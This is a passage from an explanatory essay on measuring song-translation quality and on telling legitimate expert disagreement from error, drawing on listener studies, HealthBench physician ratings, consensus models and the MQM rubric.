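If the three measures are combined into one score, the ranking also depends on how they are weighted. Subtracting each syllable distance from 1 gives rhythm scores of 0.945 for Young and 0.811 for the literal version. If rhythm, rhyme and sense have equal weight, Young scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.77. The literal version scores higher if sense gets more than about 46% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally. How much weight sense should get depends on what the translation is for, so it can't be calculated from a formula.

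The measurements also have problems. More than half of Young's syllable distance comes from the first line, where "Holy" has one syllable fewer than *Heilige*. But Mohr's *Stille* also has two syllables, and singers stretch it over the same notes. Low deducts nothing for a variation that the original song already contains. In the third line, singers have to stretch the first syllable of "Virgin" over two notes. Low would count this as a small change and deduct one point.

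The CCVO distance has a different weakness, which is that it penalizes new sounds even when they work just as well as the original ones. It measures how closely the new words resemble the old ones in sound, which is a reasonable clue to singability if the original was easy to sing. Young replaced *Schlaf*, which has an open "ah", with "Sleep", which has a closed "ee". That change alone alters two of the 19 characters in the line's code and adds about 0.11 to the line's distance. But Low says a vowel needs to suit the melody, not match the original vowel, and he lists the "ee" in "key" among the good vowels for high notes.

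Even the list of Mohr's content involves judgement. Hsu suggests calling lyrics "translated" if they keep at least 91% of the original meaning, "adapted" at 51–90% and "rewritten" at 11–50%. Young's verse keeps five of Mohr's eight items, or 62.5%, so it is an adaptation. But someone could argue that "Holy Infant" doesn't preserve "lovely boy", which would leave four items, or 50%, and make the same verse a rewriting.

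### What listeners prefer

A good score from a formula doesn't guarantee that people will like a translation. Štěpánková and Rosa compared the official Czech versions of songs from films and musicals with ordinary machine translations and with two systems they built from a small language model, CSTinyLlama-1.2B. One system wrote a whole verse at once, and the other wrote each line separately. They gave 26 people a recording of each melody and asked which of two Czech versions they would choose if they had to sing one in a musical.

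| Version | Syllable distance | Rhyme overlap | CCVO distance | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 79% |
| AI, whole verse | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Machine translation | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 47% |
| AI, line by line | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 14% |

The line-by-line system scored best or tied for best on all three formulas, but people liked it least. Its Czech was very unnatural. A developer who used only these formulas as rewards in reinforcement learning would train a model towards such lyrics.

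Participants also ranked Low's five events by importance. On average, naturalness came first and rhyme came last by a wide margin. The nine people whose top three were sense, naturalness and rhythm chose the machine translations almost as often as the official ones. The eight whose top three were singability, naturalness and rhythm chose the official versions most, followed by those from the whole-verse AI system. These groups are small, but their choices varied with their priorities even though everyone had the same task.

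In *Towards Singable Lyrics Translation Using Large Language Models*, Liu, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested whether better instructions improve a model's song translations. They collected 96 songs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o (version gpt-4o-2024-11-20) translate between Chinese, Japanese and English in all six directions, using seven different prompts. The first prompt asked for a translation of the lyrics, and the second asked for it line by line. The third also asked for the same syllable count, rhyme pattern and theme as the original, and the fourth told the model to check its syllables and rhymes. The fifth and sixth added a round of revision, and the seventh kept the whole song in one conversation.

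The researchers then set a sample of the translations to the original melodies. They lengthened notes when a line had too few syllables and fitted several syllables onto one note when it had too many. Three native speakers of each target language rated the results from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for four of the prompts and for the human-written lyrics used as a comparison.

| Lyrics | Overall | Naturalness | Fit with melody | Emotion |
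|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 3.64 | 3.66 | 3.53 | 3.78 |
| Prompt 1, simple | 3.11 | 3.36 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Prompt 2, line by line | 2.90 | 3.08 | 2.88 | 3.17 |
| Prompt 4, with checking | 3.30 | 3.35 | 3.48 | 3.44 |
| Prompt 7, whole song | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.50 |

The fourth prompt raised the fit with the melody almost to the human level, and naturalness stayed the same as with the simple prompt. Individual ratings varied by about a point, so small gaps, such as the one between prompts 4 and 7, may not be meaningful.

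Liu and colleagues also measured how closely automatic measures correlated with listeners' overall ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Syllable distance had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.16, not statistically significant), and rhyme overlap had a moderate one (0.34). COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, had a strong negative correlation (−0.76), so listeners tended to prefer lyrics with lower COMET scores. The figures combine six language directions, so the correlations could partly reflect differences between languages.

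The strongest correlation, 0.84, was with the CCVO distance, which Liu and colleagues recommend as a stand-in for human ratings. A lower distance is supposed to mean a better match, so a positive correlation should mean that listeners preferred the worse matches. The researchers interpret it as a preference for the better ones. They may have reversed the scale before calculating the correlation, but they don't say so in the paper, so the result is weak support for relying on the measure.

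Professional translators also stray far from the literal meaning. In *MAVL*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 228 English songs from animated films, along with official dubbed versions in Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean. They measured similarity in meaning with a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The highest possible score is 1.

| | Spanish | French | Korean | Japanese |
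|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the English, official dub | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Similarity to the English, Google Translate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Syllable distance, official dub | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Syllable distance, Google Translate | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Ten native speakers of each language watched clips with the translated lyrics. They gave the professional dubs much higher overall ratings than Google Translate in Spanish, Korean and Japanese, but rated Google Translate slightly higher in French, at 3.57 against 3.50. An overseer who judged quality by similarity to the English would rank Google Translate above the professionals in every language.

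Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-08-06) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (gemini-2.0-flash-001). Their own system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and later Gemini 2.5 Flash, to listen to the song, watch the scene and revise each line until the syllables fitted. With the newer model, its syllable distance in Spanish was 0.06, about half that of the official dub. Its average overall rating was close to the professionals' in Spanish and Japanese and higher in French and Korean. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they are still useful evidence about the measures.

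### Which of the five events can a program count?

A program can measure most aspects of rhyme and many aspects of rhythm. It can also check some aspects of singability and sense, but naturalness depends mainly on human judgement.

Two careful people will agree on how many syllables a line has, apart from a few words that speakers pronounce differently. They may still disagree about whether a mismatch with the original matters. Liu and colleagues discuss four lines from a human translator's Chinese version of "Do You Hear the People Sing?" None of the lines has the same number of syllables as the English, yet people have performed the version successfully.

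Stress is harder to measure. Low's example is the French line *aller mourir dans le désert*, which a translator can't render as "to go and die in the desert" because the melody would stress the last syllable and make "desert" sound like "dessert". The syllable count wouldn't reveal this. A program could look for such clashes if it had the score and a pronouncing dictionary, but Štěpánková and Rosa tried to measure stress from the lyrics alone and couldn't find a formula that captured everything important.

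A program can find which lines rhyme and even grade the rhymes. Low gives "love" and "shove" eight points, "love" and "rough" six, and "love" and "move" four. He admits people will differ about the exact values. Someone also has to decide how much rhyme matters in a particular song. Low thinks it matters most in clever comic songs, where surprising rhymes are part of the joke.

Software can check some aspects of singability. It can flag "God's grace", which puts four consonants together, or a short vowel like the one in "cap" on a long note. But Low considers singers especially competent to judge singability, which also involves more than sounds. A good translator puts the key word on the note that the composer chose to emphasise, and deciding which word is key takes judgement.

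When comparing sense, a checker can show that Young's verse omits the curls, but not whether they were worth keeping. General similarity scores are less reliable than a list of missing items. In the study by Cho and colleagues, Spanish listeners rated the official dubs 3.46 for sense and Google Translate only 2.60, but the similarity scores favored Google Translate. Listeners may have given lower sense ratings to lyrics that were awkward to sing, so their ratings may not measure meaning alone.

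Štěpánková and Rosa estimate naturalness with *perplexity*, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A lower score suggests more natural text. The line-by-line system scored 748 and the official translations 131, a clear sign that the system's lyrics were unnatural. Perplexity was less useful for comparing good lyrics. The whole-verse AI system scored 92, better than the official translations, but people chose the official ones more often. A good songwriter sometimes wants an unexpected phrase, which raises perplexity.

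Woźniak (2024), in *Translation Fidelity Assessment*, is more optimistic and calls every event except singability relatively quantifiable. In his system, people score each line from 1 to 5 for sense (weighted 30%), naturalness (25%), rhythm (20%), rhyme (15%) and style (10%), with style replacing singability. But the scores still depend on judgement. He gives "My heart shines like the moon" four out of five for sense as a translation of a Chinese line meaning "The moon represents my heart", and another careful reader could give it three. His weights would also suit a translation printed in a concert programme better than one for a choir to sing, since sense and naturalness make up 55% of the score and singability isn't scored.

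## How can legitimate disagreement be told apart from error?

Suppose one reader gives Woźniak's line about the moon four out of five for sense and another gives it three. The stricter reader might care more about literal meaning, know less Chinese, or just be tired. An overseer can't tell which from the score alone, but can often find out by changing one thing and seeing whether the disagreement goes away.

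| Why two raters disagree | Example from "Silent Night" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A translator miscounts the syllables in a line | Ask the same person to rate it again later |
| Missing skill | A translator doesn't know that *lockig* means "curly" | Ask for reasons and check them |
| A vague criterion | "Keeps the imagery" could mean all of it or most of it | Reword the criterion |
| An unstated purpose | One translator imagines a choir, the other a concert programme | State the purpose |
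| Different priorities | Both imagine a choir, but one would give up a rhyme to keep the curls | Compare groups of raters |

A disagreement involves error when it comes from a slip or a lack of skill, and it is legitimate when it comes from different purposes or priorities. Disagreement can also come from a vague criterion, which is the fault of whoever wrote it and can make any of the other causes hard to detect.

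An overseer who misjudges why raters disagree will fix the wrong thing. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) examines how teams label data for AI systems, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. It cites a 2025 study of managers who blamed raters for low agreement, rejected much of their work and refused to pay for it. If the instructions were unclear, new raters would have had the same trouble.

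### Running the tests

Asking people to rate the same thing twice is simple, but researchers rarely report doing it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language-technology research did so. One of the interviewed researchers doubted that anyone had ever tried it.

Abercrombie and colleagues also found that raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, according to *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement by Xu and Jurgens (2026). If two translators with identical views each change their verdict a quarter of the time when asked again, and their slips are independent, they will also disagree with each other a quarter of the time. An overseer can therefore use the rate of self-contradiction as a benchmark, since only disagreement above that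 rate needs another explanation.

Consistency doesn't prove that a rater is right, because a translator who misunderstands *lockig* will misunderstand it again next month. To catch this, the overseer can ask raters for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked raters to label whether one sentence follows from another and to explain each label. In a second round, the raters judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. The researchers counted differing labels as legitimate variation if the reasons were valid and as errors if they weren't.

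A translator who fails the literal version of "Silent Night" because "the second line has nine syllables and the tune has six" has given a valid reason. But "the German never mentions hair" is not a valid reason, because the German does mention it. Checking reasons this way is less useful when a rater had no clear reason and makes up a respectable one afterwards.

A criterion can also be too vague to apply. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided". One rater labels Berlin a place and another an organisation, because their instructions don't cover city names that stand for governments. Adding a sentence about this to the instructions would resolve the disagreement.

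In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers from a mock bar exam in Thailand. On the ten answers where the official grading rules were clear, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75. On the other five it was −0.34, which is worse than chance. The rules didn't cover answers that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of ten, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The examiners had written the questions and model answers themselves, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

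If the Thai Bar Council added a rule for this situation, the split would probably disappear. But the strict examiner might still believe that a lawyer who can't name the relevant law deserves to fail. In that case, the new rule would settle a legitimate disagreement by choosing a side. So better agreement after rewording doesn't prove that the wording was the only problem, or that the new scores are better. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers clarified the parts of rubrics that AI judges disagreed about most. The judges then agreed more with each other, but not more with people.

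The easiest test is often to tell the experts what the output is for. Suppose two translators disagree about whether a literal translation of a verse is acceptable. An overseer tells both that a choir will sing the verse and asks them to grade the translation again. If both now fail it, they disagreed only because they had imagined different uses.

If experts still disagree, they may have different priorities. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a rubric that lists several criteria without explaining how to trade them off can support choosing either of two outputs as the winner. An overseer can check for this by asking each expert to score each quality separately. Two translators who give the same scores for sense and rhythm but prefer different versions must be weighing the two qualities differently. If their scores differ, they also disagree about how good the versions are.

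The same paper uses data from MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between AI answers. Raters' preferences went against their own scores on individual criteria in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the researchers replaced each rater's scores with the average of other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. This suggests that raters often disagreed about how well the answers met each criterion, so differences in how they weighted the criteria can't fully explain their conflicting preferences.

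Priorities can also vary between groups. Xu and Jurgens describe a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. An overseer could compare singers' judgments with those of literary translators. But group membership is only a clue, because many singers will disagree with each other, and for some tasks raters' backgrounds explain very little of the disagreement.

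It helps to order the tests so that they first look for a disagreement that could be causing others. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, sorts its raters' disagreements by cause, and one category covers those that follow from an earlier disagreement. For example, two translators who imagine different purposes for a translation may go on to disagree about rhythm, rhyme and word order. Stating the purpose first could remove all of these disagreements. *ToxiREX* also has a category for disagreements that the researchers couldn't explain, and an overseer should expect to need one too.

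### Why physicians disagree about AI answers

Medicine offers far more data on expert disagreement than song translation does. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations that OpenAI created for testing AI models. Physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Physicians disagreed about 22.5% of the cases.

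Borgohain and Mariathas first looked at what explains whether a physician answers "met" or "not met". They divided the variance, a measure of how much the judgments differ, into three parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician is judging | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician is applying | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means few physicians were much stricter or more lenient overall than the rest. When the researchers removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians aren't interchangeable, because two of them could pass the same number of replies and still disagree about which ones should pass.

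The criterion explains 15.8% of the variance because some criteria are easier to meet than others. It explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree, depending on the method. Rewriting the worst criteria would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement and differences in reply quality that every physician recognises, because the calculation has no separate category for these quality differences. The published figures allow a rough estimate of their size. If two physicians disagree on 22% of yes-or-no cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case accounts for about 61% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 58%, so the other 23 or so points of the 81.8% are differences between replies that physicians agree on.

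Even the 58% mixes real differences of opinion with noise. One physician might always want a model to send people with chest pain to hospital, while another thinks this causes needless alarm, and they would disagree again if they judged the same reply next week. A third might pass a reply in the morning but fail it when tired. HealthBench can't show which cause produced a split between "met" and "not met", because no physician judged the same case twice and 94.1% of cases had only two judges.

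Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that random variation could make up 20–40% of what is left over. They base this on a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When the diagnosis was atypia, meaning abnormal cells that aren't clearly cancer, the pathologists agreed with themselves only 53% of the time. Reading biopsies is quite different from judging chatbot replies, so their estimate is speculative.

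They found a clearer pattern when they looked at what was uncertain in each conversation. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, and 8,526 cases used the labelled ones.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
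| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, when information is missing or unclear and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, when nothing is uncertain. Before rounding, the first odds are about 2.55 times the second. A separate label for insufficient context alone multiplied the odds by only 1.56.

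Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to how often physicians disagreed, probably because they can agree that a question is open and that a good reply should admit it. They disagreed least about criteria on expressing uncertainty (19.2% of cases) and most about criteria on asking the user for more information (30.0%).

A physician judging a reply to someone who hasn't mentioned their age or medication has to imagine a patient, just as a translator without a brief has to imagine an audience. Two experts can legitimately fill either gap in different ways. However, the patient does have an age, while a client who asks for "a translation" may not have decided what it is for. An overseer can still ask the client to decide.

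Supplying the missing information probably wouldn't remove most disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The comparison also doesn't prove that missing information causes disagreement, since conversations that lack information may differ in other ways, including which criteria apply to them.

### Models that assume one hidden truth

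Many researchers handle conflicting labels by assuming that each item has one true answer and estimating how often each rater gets it wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this approach for patient records, where doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. A simple version works like this:

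1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives the wrong answer, assuming the guesses are right.
3. Guess the truth again, giving more weight to raters with fewer estimated errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

More precisely, the method looks for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. For one item, that probability is

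P(labels) = the sum over every possible truth *z* of P(*z*) × P(rater 1's label | *z*) × P(rater 2's label | *z*) × …

Here P(rater 1's label | *z*) is the probability that rater 1 would give that label if *z* were true. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that raters make mistakes independently.

This method works well when disagreement comes from carelessness. If two of five raters read the texts and three guess, the two careful raters will agree with each other unusually often. The method can use that agreement to give them more weight than the guessers, which a simple majority vote can't do.

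The method works badly when a competent minority has a different purpose in mind. Suppose five careful translators judge 20 song translations, three as texts to read and two as texts to sing. Members of each group always agree with each other, but the two groups disagree on six translations. The majority verdict is then always the readers' verdict. The method gives the readers an error rate of 0% and the singers an error rate of 30%, and repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates. The singers made no mistakes, but their error rate makes them look like careless readers.

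The two singing experts depart from the majority together on six of the 20 translations. If each had made independent mistakes on 30% of them, both would have been wrong on only about 9%, or roughly two. The larger overlap suggests a common standard or a common misunderstanding rather than carelessness.

### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists had a similar problem when they asked people about local plants or diseases, because they didn't know the accepted answers or which people knew them. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed *cultural consensus theory* to estimate both. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, it includes a check on whether the group has a single set of answers.

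They make three assumptions. Everyone's answers relate to the same answer key, people answer independently, and all the questions are equally difficult. Each person either knows an answer or guesses. If two people know the answers to shares *D*₁ and *D*₂ of the questions, and each question has *L* options, the probability that they give the same answer is

P(match) = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*

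The match rate, corrected for lucky guesses, is *D*₁ × *D*₂. Three people form three pairs, which is enough to work out how much each person knows without the answer key. Suppose the corrected match rates are 0.72 for Anna and Ben, 0.63 for Anna and Carl, and 0.56 for Ben and Carl. Then Anna knows 0.9 of the answers, Ben 0.8 and Carl 0.7, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The researchers then estimate the key by giving more weight to people who know more.

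Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Its estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the real answer key. The method also recovered the correct answer to all but one question. It got that one wrong because most students believed that the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton, when the star was Kirk Douglas.

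To check whether a single answer key fits all the raters, researchers examine how the raters' answers correlate. They calculate the *eigenvalues* of the table of correlations, which measure how much of the variation each pattern explains. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the others, a single pattern explains most of the agreement. A common rule of thumb is that the largest should be more than three times the next.

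Suppose six translators score the same set of song translations, and each pair's scores correlate at 0.6. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0, and the other five are each 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The largest is ten times the next, so a single answer key fits well.

Now suppose the translators form two camps of three, with a correlation of 0.8 within each camp and 0 between camps. Each camp produces a large eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the other four eigenvalues are 0.2. Because there are two equally large eigenvalues, a single answer key doesn't fit. This calculation is slightly simpler than the one Romney and colleagues used, but it works on the same principle.

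| Six translators | Largest eigenvalue | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone correlates at 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two camps of three: 0.8 within, 0 between | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Two camps of three: 0.8 within, 0.5 between | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Five correlate at 0.8, one at 0 with everyone | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Real cases may look more like the last two rows. Translators who judge for reading and those who judge for singing will agree about many things, such as misread words. If the two camps' judgments correlate at 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 3.7 times the next, so the group passes the three-to-one rule even though it contains two camps. An overseer should therefore also check the drop after the second eigenvalue, which is large here, from 1.1 to 0.2.

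The odd one out in the last row could be a translator who scores at random or the panel's only expert on singing. The correlations with the other scorers would look the same either way. Having that person score the translations again would help distinguish the two, because the expert would give similar scores and the random scorer wouldn't.

People whose responses don't fit a single answer key may have no shared beliefs on the question, rather than two competing sets of beliefs. Romney and colleagues analysed how people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases. People agreed closely about which diseases were contagious, and one pattern explained 69% of the variation, compared with 8% for the next. But they disagreed about which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, a traditional way of classifying treatments, and the two largest patterns explained 23% and 20%. The researchers suspected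 two rival traditions, so they separately analysed the 12 people who best fitted the main pattern, but no single answer key fitted that group either. They concluded that people in the town had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

### When there are several answer keys

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, extended the theory to groups with several keys. Each person follows one key, and the method estimates which people share a key as well as what each key contains. The correlation between any two people is the product of three numbers:

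- how closely the first person's answers follow their own key
- how closely the second person's answers follow theirs
- how similar the two keys are

For people with the same key, the similarity is 1. In the example where translators correlate at 0.8 within camps and 0.5 between them, the two keys correlate at 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so the camps have similar but not identical standards. When Anders and colleagues simulated answers from one key and from three, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of keys. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) develops a version for ordered ratings, which would suit rubric scores.

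These methods need the same people to answer many questions, so they can't explain why two translators disagree about a single verse. An overseer would first have to collect the translators' verdicts on perhaps dozens of translations.

A more basic limit is that statistics can show that camps exist, but not that each camp is right. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues asked people in rural Bangladesh 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after childbirth, a major cause of death (*Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, 2009). The 135 local women and traditional birth attendants had a strong consensus, with a largest eigenvalue more than five times the next. This consensus included the belief that evil spirits cause life-threatening bleeding, which was held by 78% of the traditional attendants and 84% of the other women, but by none of the 14 professionally trained attendants.

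Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008), in *When there is more than one answer key*, found two sets of beliefs in this population, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with trained ones. But this was not legitimate disagreement. A placenta that stays in the womb can cause dangerous bleeding, and families who blame spirits may call a traditional healer instead of a doctor. Medical evidence, not the pattern of answers, shows which group is right about this.

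Trained attendants differed clearly from the other women on only 20 of the 234 questions. High overall agreement can therefore hide a few very important disagreements.

Someone who finds that translators fall into two camps still needs to ask for their reasons, because the members of a camp can agree closely by sharing the same mistake. If one camp rejects a translated verse because a choir can't sing it, its standard is legitimate. If its members reject the verse because they all learned German from the same faulty dictionary, they are wrong, even though they agree with each other just as closely.

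### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

Once an overseer has collected conflicting verdicts, someone has to decide whether to record them all or settle on one. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that AI developers too often treat variation as noise to be minimised, because they assume that a ground truth exists when several answers may be plausible. This affects the data, training and evaluation of AI systems. Basile and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that researchers should include disagreement in their evaluations instead of forcing a consensus.

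One reason to keep the individual verdicts is that a single label can make a contested item look settled. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) covers three sets of human ratings used to test AI judges. For every criterion, raters lacked high consensus on more than a third of the items. Individual verdicts also let an evaluator distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with the minority of physicians, as Borgohain and Mariathas point out.

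Adjudication, where someone settles on a final label, is useful partly for practical reasons. A publisher can print only one version of a line. Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues thought some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still needed a single label for the next stage of their work. Discussion can also expose mistakes, such as a misreading of *lockig*, before a developer trains a model on them.

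Adjudication can produce agreement without good reasons. Raters may give in to the most senior person in the room, or accept a compromise that none of them would defend. The final label then looks more certain than the evidence justifies.

I think the best approach is to settle questions of fact and keep legitimate differences. Translators should settle what *lockig* means and how many syllables a line has, but they shouldn't have to agree on whether the literal translation of "Silent Night" is good. If five translators pass it for a concert programme and the same five fail it for a choir, the overseer can record both results. When translators judge it for the same purpose but weigh its qualities differently, the overseer can record the split and their reasons. If the publisher needs one version, its editor can then choose, knowing that the choice depends on priorities.

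## How should a rubric be written when experts disagree?

An overseer who records legitimate differences still has to tell the next translator or AI judge what to look for. The translation industry already has a widely used rubric for this, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), but it works well only when the client has said what the translation is for.

### The translation trade's own rubric

Researchers on an EU-funded project published MQM in 2014, and the annual Conference on Machine Translation has used it for human evaluation since 2021. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the current version. An evaluator marks every error in a translation and gives each one a type and a severity. There are seven broad types, including accuracy, terminology, style and audience appropriateness. Organisations can choose their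 own penalties, but these are the usual ones:

| Severity | Penalty points | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | The evaluator would prefer something else, or the translator isn't to blame |
| Minor | 1 | The error has a limited effect on how usable the text is |
| Major | 5 | The error seriously affects understanding or use |
| Critical | 25 | The error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious harm |

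The evaluator multiplies each penalty by a weight for its error type, adds up the results and calculates

score = 100 − 100 × (total penalty / number of words)

The weights depend on the job, and the pass mark can too. A law firm might count accuracy errors more heavily than style errors, while an advertiser might do the opposite. In one example, a buyer of legal translation accepts up to five penalty points per thousand words, while a buyer of user-written technical help accepts up to 28.

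All of this assumes that somebody has specified the job. *MQM Terminology*, a glossary from the web standards body W3C, defines an error as a breach of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications". The linguist Alan Melby developed the definition of quality behind MQM (Lommel, 2013). A good translation, by his definition, is as accurate and fluent as its audience and purpose require and meets whatever else the parties agreed.

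Without a specification, the same arithmetic can rank a translation that can't be sung above one that can. Omission is one of MQM's accuracy errors, and John Freeman Young's "Silent Night" omits the sleepers, the lonely watch and the curls from Mohr's 22-word first verse. If an evaluator treats these three omissions as minor errors, Young's version scores 100 − 100 × 3/22, or about 86. If they are major errors, it scores about 32. The literal version, which can't be sung, omits nothing and scores 100. To judge a text for singing, the evaluator would have to ignore most omissions and penalise lines that don't fit the tune.

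MQM also suits long documents better than verses. If a translation is allowed ten penalty points per thousand words, a 22-word verse is allowed only 0.22 of a point, so a single minor error fails it. One large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that the scores were too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. A translation also starts with 100 points and can only lose them, so a translator gets no credit for a brilliant rhyme.

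Lommel and colleagues don't expect evaluators to agree about individual sentences, where "two linguists are bound to have three opinions on the same issue". They attribute this to the ambiguity of language rather than poor training. They expect trained evaluators to agree more on larger samples, and they advise against scoring fewer than about 250 words unless the whole text is shorter. But two evaluators can give a long document the same total while marking different errors in it. Agreement on the total is enough for a buyer deciding whether to pay an agency, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know what a model should do differently.

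### A three-layer rubric for a sung carol

MQM's neutral severity is a useful idea, because it lets an evaluator write down a preference without charging the translator for it. An overseer can extend this into a rubric with three layers:

- *universal errors*, which are wrong for any plausible purpose
- *purpose-conditional criteria*, which apply only under a stated purpose
- *recorded preferences*, which evaluators write down but don't score

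For the first verse of "Silent Night", it might look like this:

| Layer | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Universal errors | The English contradicts the German, for example by giving the child straight hair | Fail |
| | A line is missing by accident | Fail |
| Purpose-conditional criteria | *If a choir will sing it:* every line fits the melody, allowing small changes such as one syllable sung on two notes | Pass or fail for singing |
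| | *If a choir will sing it:* stressed syllables fall on strong beats | Pass or fail for singing |
| | *If a concert programme will print it:* all of Mohr's images are there, or a note says which are missing | Pass or fail for reading |
| Recorded preferences | Keeping the curls in a sung version, or using the space for something else | Comment only |
| | Old-fashioned words such as "yon" | Comment only |
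| | Taking the holy pair to be Mary and the child, or Mary and Joseph | Comment only |

Young's verse passes for singing but fails for reading, unless the programme includes a note on what he left out. The literal version passes only for reading. A version with straight hair fails for both, even if it is easy to sing. The two translators who disagreed about the literal version could both accept these scores.

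A panel could easily list a violation of its own taste as a universal error. One safeguard is to ask whether any competent client could want a translation that breaks the rule. By that test, translating curly hair as straight is a universal error, but leaving out the curls is not. If translators who share a purpose still disagree, and each has a valid reason, the entry becomes a recorded preference.

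It also helps to test a draft rubric on work that people already accept. Low's advice that a hymn for an untrained congregation needs exactly the right number of syllables is plausible but too strict as a criterion, at least for a tune that everyone knows. Young's verse would fail it by two syllables, yet English-speaking congregations have sung the verse for generations.

A dull verse can pass this rubric. If a developer used only the scored layers as a reward, training would not push a model to write anything better than adequate. The rubric is better at screening out bad versions than at finding the best one. People can choose among the versions that pass, and the developer can learn from the recorded preferences what they chose and why.

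When criteria conflict, as rhyme and imagery often do, setting a minimum for each and reporting the results separately leaves the choice to the client.

### Does stating the purpose help?

Two studies have tested whether an AI model translates better when its instructions state the translation's purpose and audience. Both used MQM categories to measure the results.

Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, compared five English versions of corporate philosophy statements from the investor reports of 33 Japanese companies: the company's official translation, Google Translate, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) with a minimal prompt, ChatGPT with a specification, and Google's translation revised by ChatGPT with a specification. The specification described the source text, the audience, the tone and the aim of appealing to global investors.

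Two professional evaluators counted errors, with style errors weighted about twice as heavily as accuracy errors. The table shows the average weighted error score for the four machine versions, where lower is better.

| Version | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 |
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| ChatGPT with specification | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| Google revised by ChatGPT with specification | 0.38 | 1.03 |

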